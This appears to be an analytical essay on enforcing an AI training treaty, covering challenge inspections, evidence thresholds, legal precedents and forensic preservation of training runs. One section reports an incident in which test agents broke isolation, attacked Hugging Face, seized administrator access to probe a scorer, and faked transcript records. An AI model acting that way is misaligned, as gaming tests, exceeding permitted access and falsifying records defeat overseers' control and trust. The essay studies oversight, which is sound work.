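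The consensus requirement looks like a serious weakness. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so on a plain reading of Article X each could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own verification programmes and giving them everything the technical body collects, but satellite images and intercepted messages are a poor substitute for on-site inspections.

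Inspectors on site can count the chips, compare the cabling with the declared layout, question staff and obtain logs directly from the machines. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for monitoring technology that does not yet exist. Access helps less if the operator has spent the 24 hours before they arrive deleting logs or sending the weights abroad over the network, and searching vehicles at the gate wouldn't prevent either. The call for an inspection would need to come with an order to preserve data, and probably with control over the site's network connections.

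### The precedent in chemical disarmament

Scher and colleagues modelled Article X on the 1993 *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Under the convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, whether or not that state has declared it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

The chemical treaty makes an inspection much harder to block. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it because the council considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

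The inspectors take longer to get inside, however. The rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, require the OPCW to tell the accused state the location at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive in the country. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the full procedure. The two sides may then negotiate the exact boundary of the site, and the state can delay access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives, or five days including the 12-hour notice period.

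Securing the site is meant to prevent the removal of evidence during this wait. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the accused state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves, using traffic logs, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the boundary, they take over the monitoring and may inspect departing vehicles, subject to limits that protect secrets. They may not search people leaving on foot or in private cars. The exemption makes some sense for drums of chemicals, but someone could carry a model's weights out on a drive in a pocket. The MIRI draft does allow officials to inspect people as they leave.

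Inside, the host can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. An AI treaty could not let the host log off computers without defeating the inspection, because the inspectors need to examine them. It would need another way to protect trade secrets, such as letting inspectors run agreed tests on the machines and take away only the results.

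Nobody knows how well the chemical procedure works in practice. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, as Baker and colleagues note, and there is no public record of any state requesting one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the procedure "uncharted territory" when he considered using it after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. One likely reason no state is known to have requested an inspection is that doing so is risky. The requesting government has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it.

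## How evidence and the cost of error determine the measure

A government that requests an inspection and finds nothing may only be embarrassed. An inspectorate that wrongly switches off a data centre does more damage, but if it waits, a prohibited training run may finish. How sure it must be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and simple algebra gives the threshold.

### The break-even probability

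Let p be the probability that the developer is carrying out a prohibited training run, H the harm that a measure would prevent if so, and C the cost of the measure, in the same units as H. H can be much smaller than the total harm the run might do. For example, if the developer has already copied the finished weights abroad, suspending its chips may prevent little harm, however dangerous the model is.

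When the cost falls only on the suspected developer, the calculation includes it only if the developer is innocent. This assumes that someone who breaks a valid rule has no claim to the profits from breaking it.

- If the inspectorate acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the developer is innocent and loses C. The expected loss is (1 − p)C.
- If it does nothing, there is a probability p that the harm occurs. The expected loss is pH.

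Acting is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives p(C + H) > C, so the inspectorate should act when p exceeds C/(C + H).

Bystanders, unlike a wrongly suspected developer, lose C whether or not the suspicion is true. Acting is then better when pH exceeds C, so p must exceed C/H. This threshold is always higher than the one that applies when only a wrongly suspected developer loses C. With a loss of 5 and a preventable harm of 10, for example, p must exceed 50% rather than 33%. If bystanders would lose more than the harm prevented, even certainty that the suspicion is true doesn't justify acting.

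Many measures hurt both bystanders and the suspect. If bystanders lose B whether or not the suspect is guilty, and an innocent suspect loses S, the same reasoning gives a threshold of (B + S)/(H + S).

### Comparing each measure with the next narrower one

An inspectorate can usually choose among several measures, so it should ask what a wider measure would add to a narrower one. The numbers below are invented, and each row includes only the additional cost and the additional harm prevented.

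| Choice | Added cost | Who bears it | Added harm prevented | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order instead of nothing | 0.1 | Suspect, if innocent | 5 | 0.1/5.1 = about 2% |
| Access suspension as well as preservation | 2 | Suspect, if innocent | 20 | 2/22 = about 9% |
| Shutdown as well as a suspension that works | 3 | Bystanders | 4 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Shutdown after a suspension that fails | 3 | Bystanders | 20 | 3/20 = 15% |

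A shutdown needs such strong evidence in the third row because the suspension has already prevented most of the harm. In the fourth row, the suspension achieves nothing because the developer can move its job to unidentified chips in the same building. The shutdown now prevents harm of 20, so it needs only 15% confidence that the run is prohibited. An engineer's report that the suspension isn't working can therefore justify a shutdown even though the evidence against the developer hasn't changed.

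Comparing a shutdown only with doing nothing more can make it look like the right measure when a suspension would be better. Suppose that the probability p that the suspicion is true is 30%, and that a preservation order is already in place. A shutdown would prevent 24 units of harm if the suspicion is true, for an expected benefit of 7.2. It would also do 3 units of harm to bystanders in either case and 2 to the developer if it is innocent, for an expected harm of 4.4 and a net benefit of 2.8. A suspension alone would prevent 20 of the 24 units, for an expected benefit of 6. It would spare the bystanders, so its expected harm is only 1.4 and its net benefit is 4.6.

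In the earlier examples, a lone detector flag gave a probability of about 3%, which under these thresholds would justify preservation. One independent item of corroboration raised the probability to 39%, which would also justify a suspension. Two items raised it to 93%, which would justify adding a shutdown even to a suspension that works.

Those percentages, however, are probabilities of undeclared training of any kind, and p must be the probability of prohibited training. If only half of the undeclared runs are prohibited, the three figures fall to about 1.6%, 20% and 46%. The flag would then no longer justify the preservation order, and two items of corroboration would no longer justify the shutdown. The inspectorate could narrow the preservation order to cover fewer machines. If that halved the order's cost without losing useful evidence, its threshold would fall to 1%.

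Time affects the thresholds too. If suspending a developer for ten days costs 2 units, suspending it for thirty will cost at least 6, so the threshold for ordering all thirty at the outset is at least 6/26, or 23%. An inspectorate that expects the provider's job records tomorrow should also consider waiting for them. H is then only the harm that suspending today instead of tomorrow would prevent. That harm may be small if the run has three weeks left, but it could be nearly the whole 20 if the run will finish tonight.

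### When the feared harm is catastrophic

Supporters of a treaty like the MIRI draft fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. If H is that large, the rule seems to permit almost any measure. If the harm to bystanders is 3 and H is 3 million, the threshold probability for a shutdown is one in a million, and an anonymous postcard might be enough evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous but very improbable reward.

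Part of the answer is that H includes only the harm that a measure prevents beyond what narrower measures would prevent. If a suspension reliably stops the run, closing the rest of the building prevents almost no further harm, however dangerous the model would have been. But the suspension has to be extremely reliable. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, closing the building still prevents an expected harm of 3,000, a thousandth of 3 million, and a suspicion of 0.1% would justify it.

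The authority can also cause a disaster by mistake. Under the MIRI draft, governments could eventually bomb a data centre, and a false alarm between nuclear powers might start a war. Acting and not acting then both carry a small probability of catastrophe, and C is far more than 3. Investigators also cannot measure a one-in-a-million suspicion, because the chance that they have misread a sensor is much greater than that. These objections are strong against drastic action but weak against an overnight suspension of one cluster, because a suspension is unlikely to start a war and the true probability could also be higher than the estimate.

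If a sufficiently frightening allegation needs almost no evidence, a rival company or hostile government can close a data centre by inventing one. Investigators should therefore give less weight to claims from anyone who gains from being believed. But this discounting doesn't help when the evidence comes from the inspectorate's own meter or from someone with nothing to gain.

The rule would also apply to many cases. In the earlier example, 1 cluster in 1,000 was running undeclared training. Suppose that one in a hundred of those runs was prohibited and dangerous. The probability for any given cluster would then be 1 in 100,000 before the inspectorate received any signal. That is already ten times the threshold, so the inspectorate could shut down all 100,000 clusters. Bystanders would lose at least 300,000 units, and probably far more because they would have nowhere else to move their work.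 A legislature would soon take the power away. But preventing one disaster would be worth 3 million units, so the shutdown would still be justified on these figures unless the wider damage was about ten times the 300,000. Repeated use also matters little in an emergency that really will happen only once.

These replies raise the threshold in many cases, but none sets a minimum for p. Legislators would have to choose one in advance, for example by requiring reasonable suspicion before any shutdown, however great the alleged harm. Such a minimum will sometimes prevent a shutdown that the arithmetic would justify. That risk seems worth taking, because without a minimum the power to order a shutdown depends mainly on how frightening an allegation is.

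### Proportionality in European law

European courts reach some of the same conclusions without estimating probabilities. The EU's Court of Justice set out the usual stages of the proportionality test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. A measure must pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it. It must also be necessary, which means the authority has to choose the least burdensome of the suitable measures available. Its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

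An account pause would be unsuitable if its only purpose were to stop a job already running, because a pause blocks only new work. A shutdown would be unnecessary if a suspension would stop that job equally well.

The third row of the table is harder because the shutdown prevents 4 more units of harm than the suspension, so the developer can't win simply by pointing out that a narrower measure exists. A court would have to weigh the extra protection against the extra burden. If p were 40%, the expected extra benefit of the shutdown would be 1.6 and the burden on bystanders 3, so the burden would be excessive. Judges are unlikely to calculate it that way, but they would make a similar comparison.

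Proportionality also has a limit that the decision rule lacks. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction of a right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of that right. An authority can't satisfy Article 52 merely by showing that a restriction does more good than harm.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the value of a hearing

American courts use a balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the government must follow before it takes something away. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, officials reviewed his medical reports, told him they thought his disability had ended, and stopped the payments after he replied in writing. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

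The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge because officials relied mainly on written medical evidence, he could see and answer their reasons, and he would receive the missed payments if he won later.

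The private interest corresponds roughly to C, and the public interest to H. But the Court was deciding how much procedure Eldridge should have received, and the decision rule concerns how much evidence an authority needs. The same kind of arithmetic can still show whether a safeguard is worth the delay. Suppose that p is 39%, that a suspension would cause an innocent developer a loss of 2, and that a preservation order already protects the evidence. Suppose also that giving suspects six hours to explain would clear half of the innocent ones.

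- The safeguard saves 0.61 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.61 units on average.
- If the suspicion is true, the delay allows some harm. At 39%, this outweighs the saving only if more than about 1.6 units of harm would occur in those six hours.

The inspectorate should therefore hear the developer first if the run has weeks left. If the run will finish within the six hours, the inspectorate should suspend it first and hear the developer immediately afterwards.

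The parties in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often officials made mistakes, with one side citing a reversal rate of 58.6% and the other 3.3%. The higher figure covered only decisions appealed at a particular stage, while the lower one was a share of all benefit denials and left out mistakes that officials had corrected at an earlier review. Reversal rates for an AI inspectorate's suspensions could differ in a similar way. If nearly all wrongly suspended developers appeal and few others do, most appeals might succeed even though most suspensions were right. An inspectorate would need to publish the total number of suspensions as well as the number that courts overturned.

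The length of a wrongful loss matters too. A person whose benefits had ended could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and the Court accepted that this might cause significant hardship. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Paying the benefits later would not undo that. A small AI company could similarly lose its customers during a suspension, and returning its chips would then help little. A government could compensate the company, but taxpayers would bear the cost, and C would be no smaller for society as a whole.

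### Interim measures against Meta

EU competition law has a test specifically for orders during an investigation. Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission impose interim measures if it finds an infringement "at first sight" (prima facie) and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission has used this power twice since the regulation took effect, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019 and against Meta in 2026.

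The case against Meta concerned rival AI assistants' access to its messaging service WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. According to Schrepel's *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026), Meta let them back in in March 2026 for a fee of about 5 to 13 euro cents per message. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June, it announced that Meta had five working days to restore free access on the old terms (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

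The Commission acted quickly mainly because a final decision might come too late. Small assistants could lose their access to users while the market was still forming, and a fine years later would not restore them. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a study made for the Commission, which found that competition investigations into whether a company broke the rules take almost four years on average. In the decision rule, H is the harm that a later order could not repair. The harm from a developer's prohibited model might be of this kind once copies had spread.

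The order against Meta was also limited. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) stressed that the Commission was only asking Meta to return to its earlier practice. The Broadcom order was similarly specific. In *Case AT.40608* (2019), the European Commission told Broadcom to stop applying certain exclusivity clauses in its agreements with six manufacturers, and not to agree to equivalent ones with them while the order lasted.

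Under the decision rule, the threshold depends on who pays for free access, which is disputed. If Meta alone pays, its lost fees count only if its policy turns out to be lawful, and the threshold is C/(C + H). The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports Meta's argument that the European companies that pay for the service are subsidising its competitors. If so, the cost falls on third parties, and the threshold rises to C/H, so the Commission would need a stronger case.

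The phrase "at first sight" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation, and the Commission did not have to give a percentage for it. In October 2026, the Paris Court of Appeals upheld separate French interim measures against Meta after finding that its dealings with news publishers "may constitute" an abuse, according to *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026). However, according to an analysis of the WhatsApp order on Mondaq, the burden of proof for EU interim measures is fairly high, and the Commission must meet the full standard of proof in its final decision.

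In the WhatsApp case, the main facts were public, and much of the doubt was about the law. Schrepel writes that the Commission used a new legal route, under which rivals did not have to show that access to WhatsApp was indispensable. An AI inspectorate could be unsure of both the facts and the law. If it were 90% sure that a company had trained a model for a forbidden customer, but only 60% sure that the rule was valid, the probability of a breach would be 54%.

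Authorities sometimes get such cases wrong. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, the leading supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license its copyrighted system for collecting that data to competitors in Germany (Hogan Lovells, 2019). A court suspended the order within months. According to the Mondaq analysis, the court had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not accept that the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order. According to Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, the company's appeal against the WhatsApp order reached the EU's General Court in August 2026.

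This precedent helps an AI inspectorate least on speed. The Commission took six months from opening the WhatsApp investigation to making the order, and almost four months in the Broadcom case, but a training run on 10,000 chips could finish in little more than a day.

### Protections that do not depend on the sum

Much of that time went to letting the company answer. In February 2026, four months before the order, the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026) set out the right of reply and made clear that the objections did not prejudge the outcome. Broadcom had about four weeks to respond. A company has a right to be heard even if a calculation shows that hearing it would waste time because the evidence is overwhelming. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court similarly held that the government must give people some kind of hearing before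 it finally takes their property, with "notice of the case" and a chance to answer it. In an emergency, a statute may let the authority act first and hear the company afterwards.

The decision rule lets a large enough H make up for a tiny p, but Article 8 requires a minimum of evidence however serious the harm. The Commission must find both an infringement at first sight and a risk of irreparable harm, so it can't replace missing evidence of an infringement with a more alarming account of the harm. A similar test for AI training would give a developer some protection against an allegation of extreme harm that had almost no evidence behind it. It would also prevent the inspectorate from acting in the rare case where such an allegation was true.

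An authority also needs a legal power to make the order, even when the evidence and the risks of error favour making it. Dechert's *EU Seeks to Impose Interim Measures in Broadcom Antitrust Probe* (2019) explains that in 1980, before any legislation mentioned interim measures in competition cases, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to end infringements implied a power to order such measures. An inspectorate that wants to stop a training run should not count on a court to infer a similar power, particularly where lawyers already question the underlying authority, as they do with the US rule on remote access to chips.

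Time limits protect a developer from another weakness of the rule. Each time a ten-day suspension expires, the inspectorate would weigh the developer's losses over the next ten days against the harm still to be prevented, ignoring its earlier losses. With the figures in the table, it could keep renewing the order at a probability of just over 9%, and an innocent developer might lose its chips for a year. Finding nothing after weeks of searching should lower p, but investigators may be slow to admit that. The WhatsApp order ends after at most three years, even if the investigation is still open. Three years of idle chips would be close to a permanent ban for an AI developer, so an order that stops training needs a much shorter limit.

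## Preserving the computing environment

A preservation order lets training continue, so an inspectorate can issue one on weaker evidence than a suspension requires and keep it in force longer. The main difficulty is deciding what the order should cover. A training run leaves evidence in storage, in the memory of running machines, in the provider's logs and in the building's cabling, and some of it is lost when someone restarts a computer.

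### What it takes to reconstruct a run

The most informative single item is a full checkpoint. A model's weights are enough to run it, but resuming training also requires the optimizer's running averages, the number of steps completed, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, and a common mix of number formats, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or about 980 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

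A checkpoint helps to settle whether a training run passed a FLOP limit, but it is not enough on its own. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If a model's last checkpoint records 600,000 steps and the configuration file gives 4 million tokens per step, the model was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens.

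- 600,000 × 4 million = 2.4 × 10^12 tokens.
- 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 × 10^12 = about 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP.

That total is just over the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. At 3 million tokens per step, it would be about 7.6 × 10^23, which is under the ceiling. Investigators who kept the checkpoint but lost the configuration file couldn't tell whether the run exceeded the limit. If they have the file but suspect the developer altered it, they can check it against the scheduler's logs, because the larger run would occupy the earlier cluster of 1,024 chips for about 29 days and the smaller one for less than 22.

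| Item | What it can establish | What usually destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Model size, steps completed | Automatic deletion of older copies |
| Code and configuration | Training method, tokens per step | Later versions |
| Data manifest (a list of the training files) | What the model learned from | Edits, deletion |
| Scheduler and access logs | Which chips ran the job, who started it | Automatic expiry |
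| Telemetry | Whether the chips' activity fits the logs | Expiry, or averaging into coarser readings |
| Container images (the packaged software a job runs in) | The exact software needed to repeat the run | Routine clean-up |
| Encryption keys | Nothing directly, but they make the rest readable | Deletion, loss of power |
| Physical arrangement of the chips | Which chips could train together | Recabling |

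An order should expressly cover encryption keys. Data centres normally encrypt their storage, and a key may exist only in a key-management service or in the memory of a running machine. Deleting the only copy of a key in effect deletes all the data it protects. The order should also cover the physical arrangement of the machines, because a map of the cables can show that two groups the developer declared as separate could have worked as one.

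### Collecting the most perishable evidence first

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* in 2006, for ordinary computers. The guide's main principle, that investigators should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, also applies to AI clusters.

Investigators should begin by stopping automatic deletion, which takes minutes and disturbs nothing else. Training software often keeps only the latest few checkpoints, and logging systems discard entries after a fixed number of days. The provider has to switch off these routines for the named accounts and block the customer from deleting files or keys. It should also take a snapshot, a view of the storage at one moment that later edits cannot change. It is safest to do all this before the customer hears of the investigation. Similarly,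 the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* lets an authority require a provider to make a backup copy within two business days, without first telling the customer. Two days may be reasonable for copying a large store of data, but deletion has to stop within an hour.

Volatile evidence, which is lost when a machine loses power, comes next. The NIST guide lists network connections, login sessions, running processes and the contents of memory. Recording network connections can be urgent, since they may show that someone is sending model weights abroad.

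The chips' memory holds the current parameters, but making the training software save an extra checkpoint is usually better than copying all of that memory. The 1,024 H100s have about 82 terabytes in total, more than 80 times the size of a checkpoint, and copies made at slightly different moments would mix parameters from different training steps. The developer wrote or configured the training software and could have tampered with it, so investigators should record the running processes before it saves the checkpoint.

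They can then copy the storage and compute a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different string. If the inspectorate keeps the hashes, it can later detect any change to the files, even if it never held them. But a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since investigators hashed it. If the developer falsified a log before then, the hash will match the falsified version.

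A custody record lists who held each copy, when, and what they did with it. NIST's 2025 recommendations on incident response call for protecting the integrity of the investigators' own records as well as the evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations of AI models under the AI Act, makes this harder by allowing the European Commission to require a company to disable logging of the Commission's access to a model. This keeps the company from learning what the evaluators are testing, but it also removes an independent record of what they did. The Commission should therefore keep its own log and deposit a hash of it with someone else.

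Investigators would seal equipment last, and only when the hardware is itself evidence, for example because they suspect hidden cables, altered firmware (the low-level software inside a device) or more chips than the operator declared. They would photograph the racks, note serial numbers and attach numbered tamper-evident seals. If they are securing a site for a challenge inspection, they may need to do this before the inspectors arrive.

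### Letting the run continue, pausing it or freezing the machines

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1,024 chips rents for $2 an hour and that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month.

If the run continues, storage is almost the only cost of preservation. A hundred checkpoints would take up 98 terabytes and cost about $2,000 a month to store, and the developer would lose no training time. Investigators would also gain new telemetry and logs each day. However, they would lose the state of the machines at the moment of suspicion, except for what they had already captured. The run may also finish, and the weights may be moved off site.

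Investigators can instead wait for the next checkpoint and then hold the job while they copy everything. If the job saves every hour, they wait an hour at most. If copying then took two hours, the idle chips would cost about $4,100, and the job could resume where it left off. Investigators would still lose anything in memory that the checkpoint omits, and a developer who knew they were waiting could delay the next save. The provider may be able to force a save. Cloud companies that rent out spare machines cheaply give a short warning before taking them back, and many training jobs save a checkpoint when the warning arrives. Even a two-hour hold is an access suspension, so it needs the evidence and legal power that a suspension requires.

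Freezing the machines costs about $49,000 a day, or $490,000 for ten days, and can easily destroy the evidence investigators want. Cutting the power erases the memory. Halting only some of the chips with the power on isn't much safer, because the others time out after some minutes and the job crashes. All the chips have to stop at the same time, and the machines then have to stay powered and disconnected from the network.

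To preserve evidence, investigators should therefore let the run continue by default and save an extra checkpoint if the software can produce one. They should freeze machines only for a specific reason, such as a key that exists only in memory or a person seen deleting files. If they mainly want to stop the model from being completed, they need a suspension and should justify it as one.

### What outsiders could reconstruct at OpenAI

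In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the evidence. The inquiry was voluntary and concerned a test rather than suspected prohibited training, but an inspectorate would need many of the same records.

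METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on two main sources. One is a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a store of software packages. The other is a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. From these the researchers established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They also reconstructed the apparent motive, which was mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

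The researchers also used the two sources to estimate what was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. An inspectorate could do something similar by choosing random hours of telemetry and checking whether the scheduler's logs account for the activity in them.

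The largest gap in the evidence arose when OpenAI repaired Artifactory. Agents had gained administrator access to the system on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message on an earlier board. The switch was a sensible security measure, but METR saw only one transcript from before it. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, but by then agents had regained administrator permissions and could have edited it. METR thought significant alteration unlikely but could not rule it out. A snapshot before the repair, and another as soon as OpenAI discovered the attack, would have narrowed both gaps.

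The transcripts also had smaller gaps. They lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resets of the agents' computing environments had removed parts of many transcripts. At least 96 transcripts also contained false output, because agents had found a way to make one command appear in the record while another ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. If someone faked training logs more carefully, investigators would need a record from a system the forger couldn't access, such as the building's power meter.

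OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the agents and barred its own researchers from using it, so METR couldn't test how the model behaved under different conditions. These measures protected the model but made it much less useful as evidence. A preservation order should require the holder to keep a model in a form that investigators can run in a secure setting.

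OpenAI also controlled the selection of evidence. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and provided a broader set of 1,196 only for the researchers' third visit. OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. METR reports no important redactions beyond those it noted. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that these terms were too restrictive for the inquiry to count as independent. METR praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. An inspectorate can't count on such cooperation, so its order should let it choose the dates and search terms.

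Storing evidence was also much cheaper than analysing it. The researchers spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR found the model's analysis often unreliable and could not rule out that it had lied.

### Who should hold the weights

Preserving a model creates a second copy that somebody could steal, and the model may be dangerous if the investigators' suspicion is correct. The code and training methods are also very valuable to competitors. The order therefore has to specify who may open the copy as well as who must keep it.

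The simplest arrangement leaves the copy with the compute provider. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 2704* works this way for stored communications. The provider keeps the backup while the customer can challenge the request. If neither the customer nor the provider has started a challenge, the provider releases the backup no sooner than 14 days after the authority notifies the customer. Leaving the copy with the provider works badly when the suspected developer owns the data centre, because the developer then holds both the original and the copy.

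Splitting the encryption key removes the need to trust a single holder. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The developer, the inspectorate and a court each receive a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. The inspectorate could open the copy with the court's agreement even if the developer refused, but could not open it alone. Someone independent still has to store the encrypted files, and splitting the key gives no protection once two holders have opened them.

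Investigators can reduce that last risk by examining the model on site and taking away only their results. The EU regulation allows this, since the access it covers can include the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The outside experts the Commission appoints must maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. When an accused company wants to see unredacted documents in the Commission's file, the Commission shows them only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, and can require these people to read them at its premises. An AI inspectorate could copy most of this. But its experts would need to repeat parts of a training run, so the reviewing site would need suitable chips.

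### How much evidence the law requires

American investigators can have data preserved without going to court. Under section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*), a communications or remote computing provider must preserve records and other evidence in its possession when a government body asks. The duty lasts 90 days, and a second request extends it for another 90. The subsection does not specify any level of suspicion. Investigators generally need more justification to see the records. A court order requires "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the material is relevant to a criminal investigation, and some material requires a warrant.

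A preservation request under § 2703(f) has two weaknesses in investigations of AI training. It covers only existing records, according to the training slide *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, so investigators would have to make new requests as a run produced new logs. The statute also defines a remote computing service as one offered to the public, which probably excludes a developer's private data centre.

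Preservation requests are easy to overuse. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, objects that investigators regularly make providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts in case they need them later. It argues that the Constitution allows such a seizure without a warrant only if there is probable cause and a reasonable likelihood that someone will destroy the evidence. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), however, a federal appeals court held that the requests in that case were not a seizure, because the user could still reach his data and the government could not yet read it. That reasoning applies much better to an order to copy logs than to an order to seal machines.

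When the evidence is abroad, the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, offers a faster route than a full request for legal assistance. Article 16 requires each member to have a way of quickly preserving specified computer data, particularly when there are grounds to believe it is vulnerable to loss or modification. A preservation order can last up to 90 days, and countries may allow renewals. Under Article 29, a member preparing a formal request can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days, but China has not joined the convention. These powers serve specific criminal investigations, so they would help an AI inspectorate only where breaking the training rule was a crime.

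Keeping people away from their own property takes stronger evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001) shows. A woman told police that her husband had hidden marijuana under the couch in their trailer. He refused a search, so one officer sought a warrant while another kept him from going back inside alone for about two hours. The Court approved this eight to one because the police had probable cause and good reason to fear that he would destroy the drugs, neither searched the home nor arrested him before the warrant came, and restricted him only briefly. An inspectorate could similarly keep staff away from a cluster's controls for a few hours, while allowing escorted access for safety, but the case gives little support for sealing the building for ten days.

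EU law sets a lower threshold for ordering large online platforms to preserve documents. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, allows the Commission to make a very large platform retain any documents the Commission considers necessary for assessing compliance, and does not mention suspicion. In January 2025 the Commission ordered the social network X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. A year later, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children, the Commission extended the order to cover all internal documents and data about Grok, which X must keep until the end of 2026, GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports.

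The Commission announced the extension on 8 January, before it had opened an investigation into Grok (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). It opened one 18 days later (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). There was already public evidence of harmful images, so the Commission had some reason for suspicion when it announced the extension. An order to X may not cover Grok's training checkpoints, because Grok's developer, xAI, may hold them.

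A broad preservation order can harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleged that it had been deleting a significant part of ChatGPT's output logs since December 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*). On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

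OpenAI objected in its filing *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence in the record supported it. Magistrate Judge Wang refused to reconsider, and District Judge Stein upheld her order, as MediaPost's *Lawsuit Fatigue* reports. OpenAI kept the conversations in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, according to its statement in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025).

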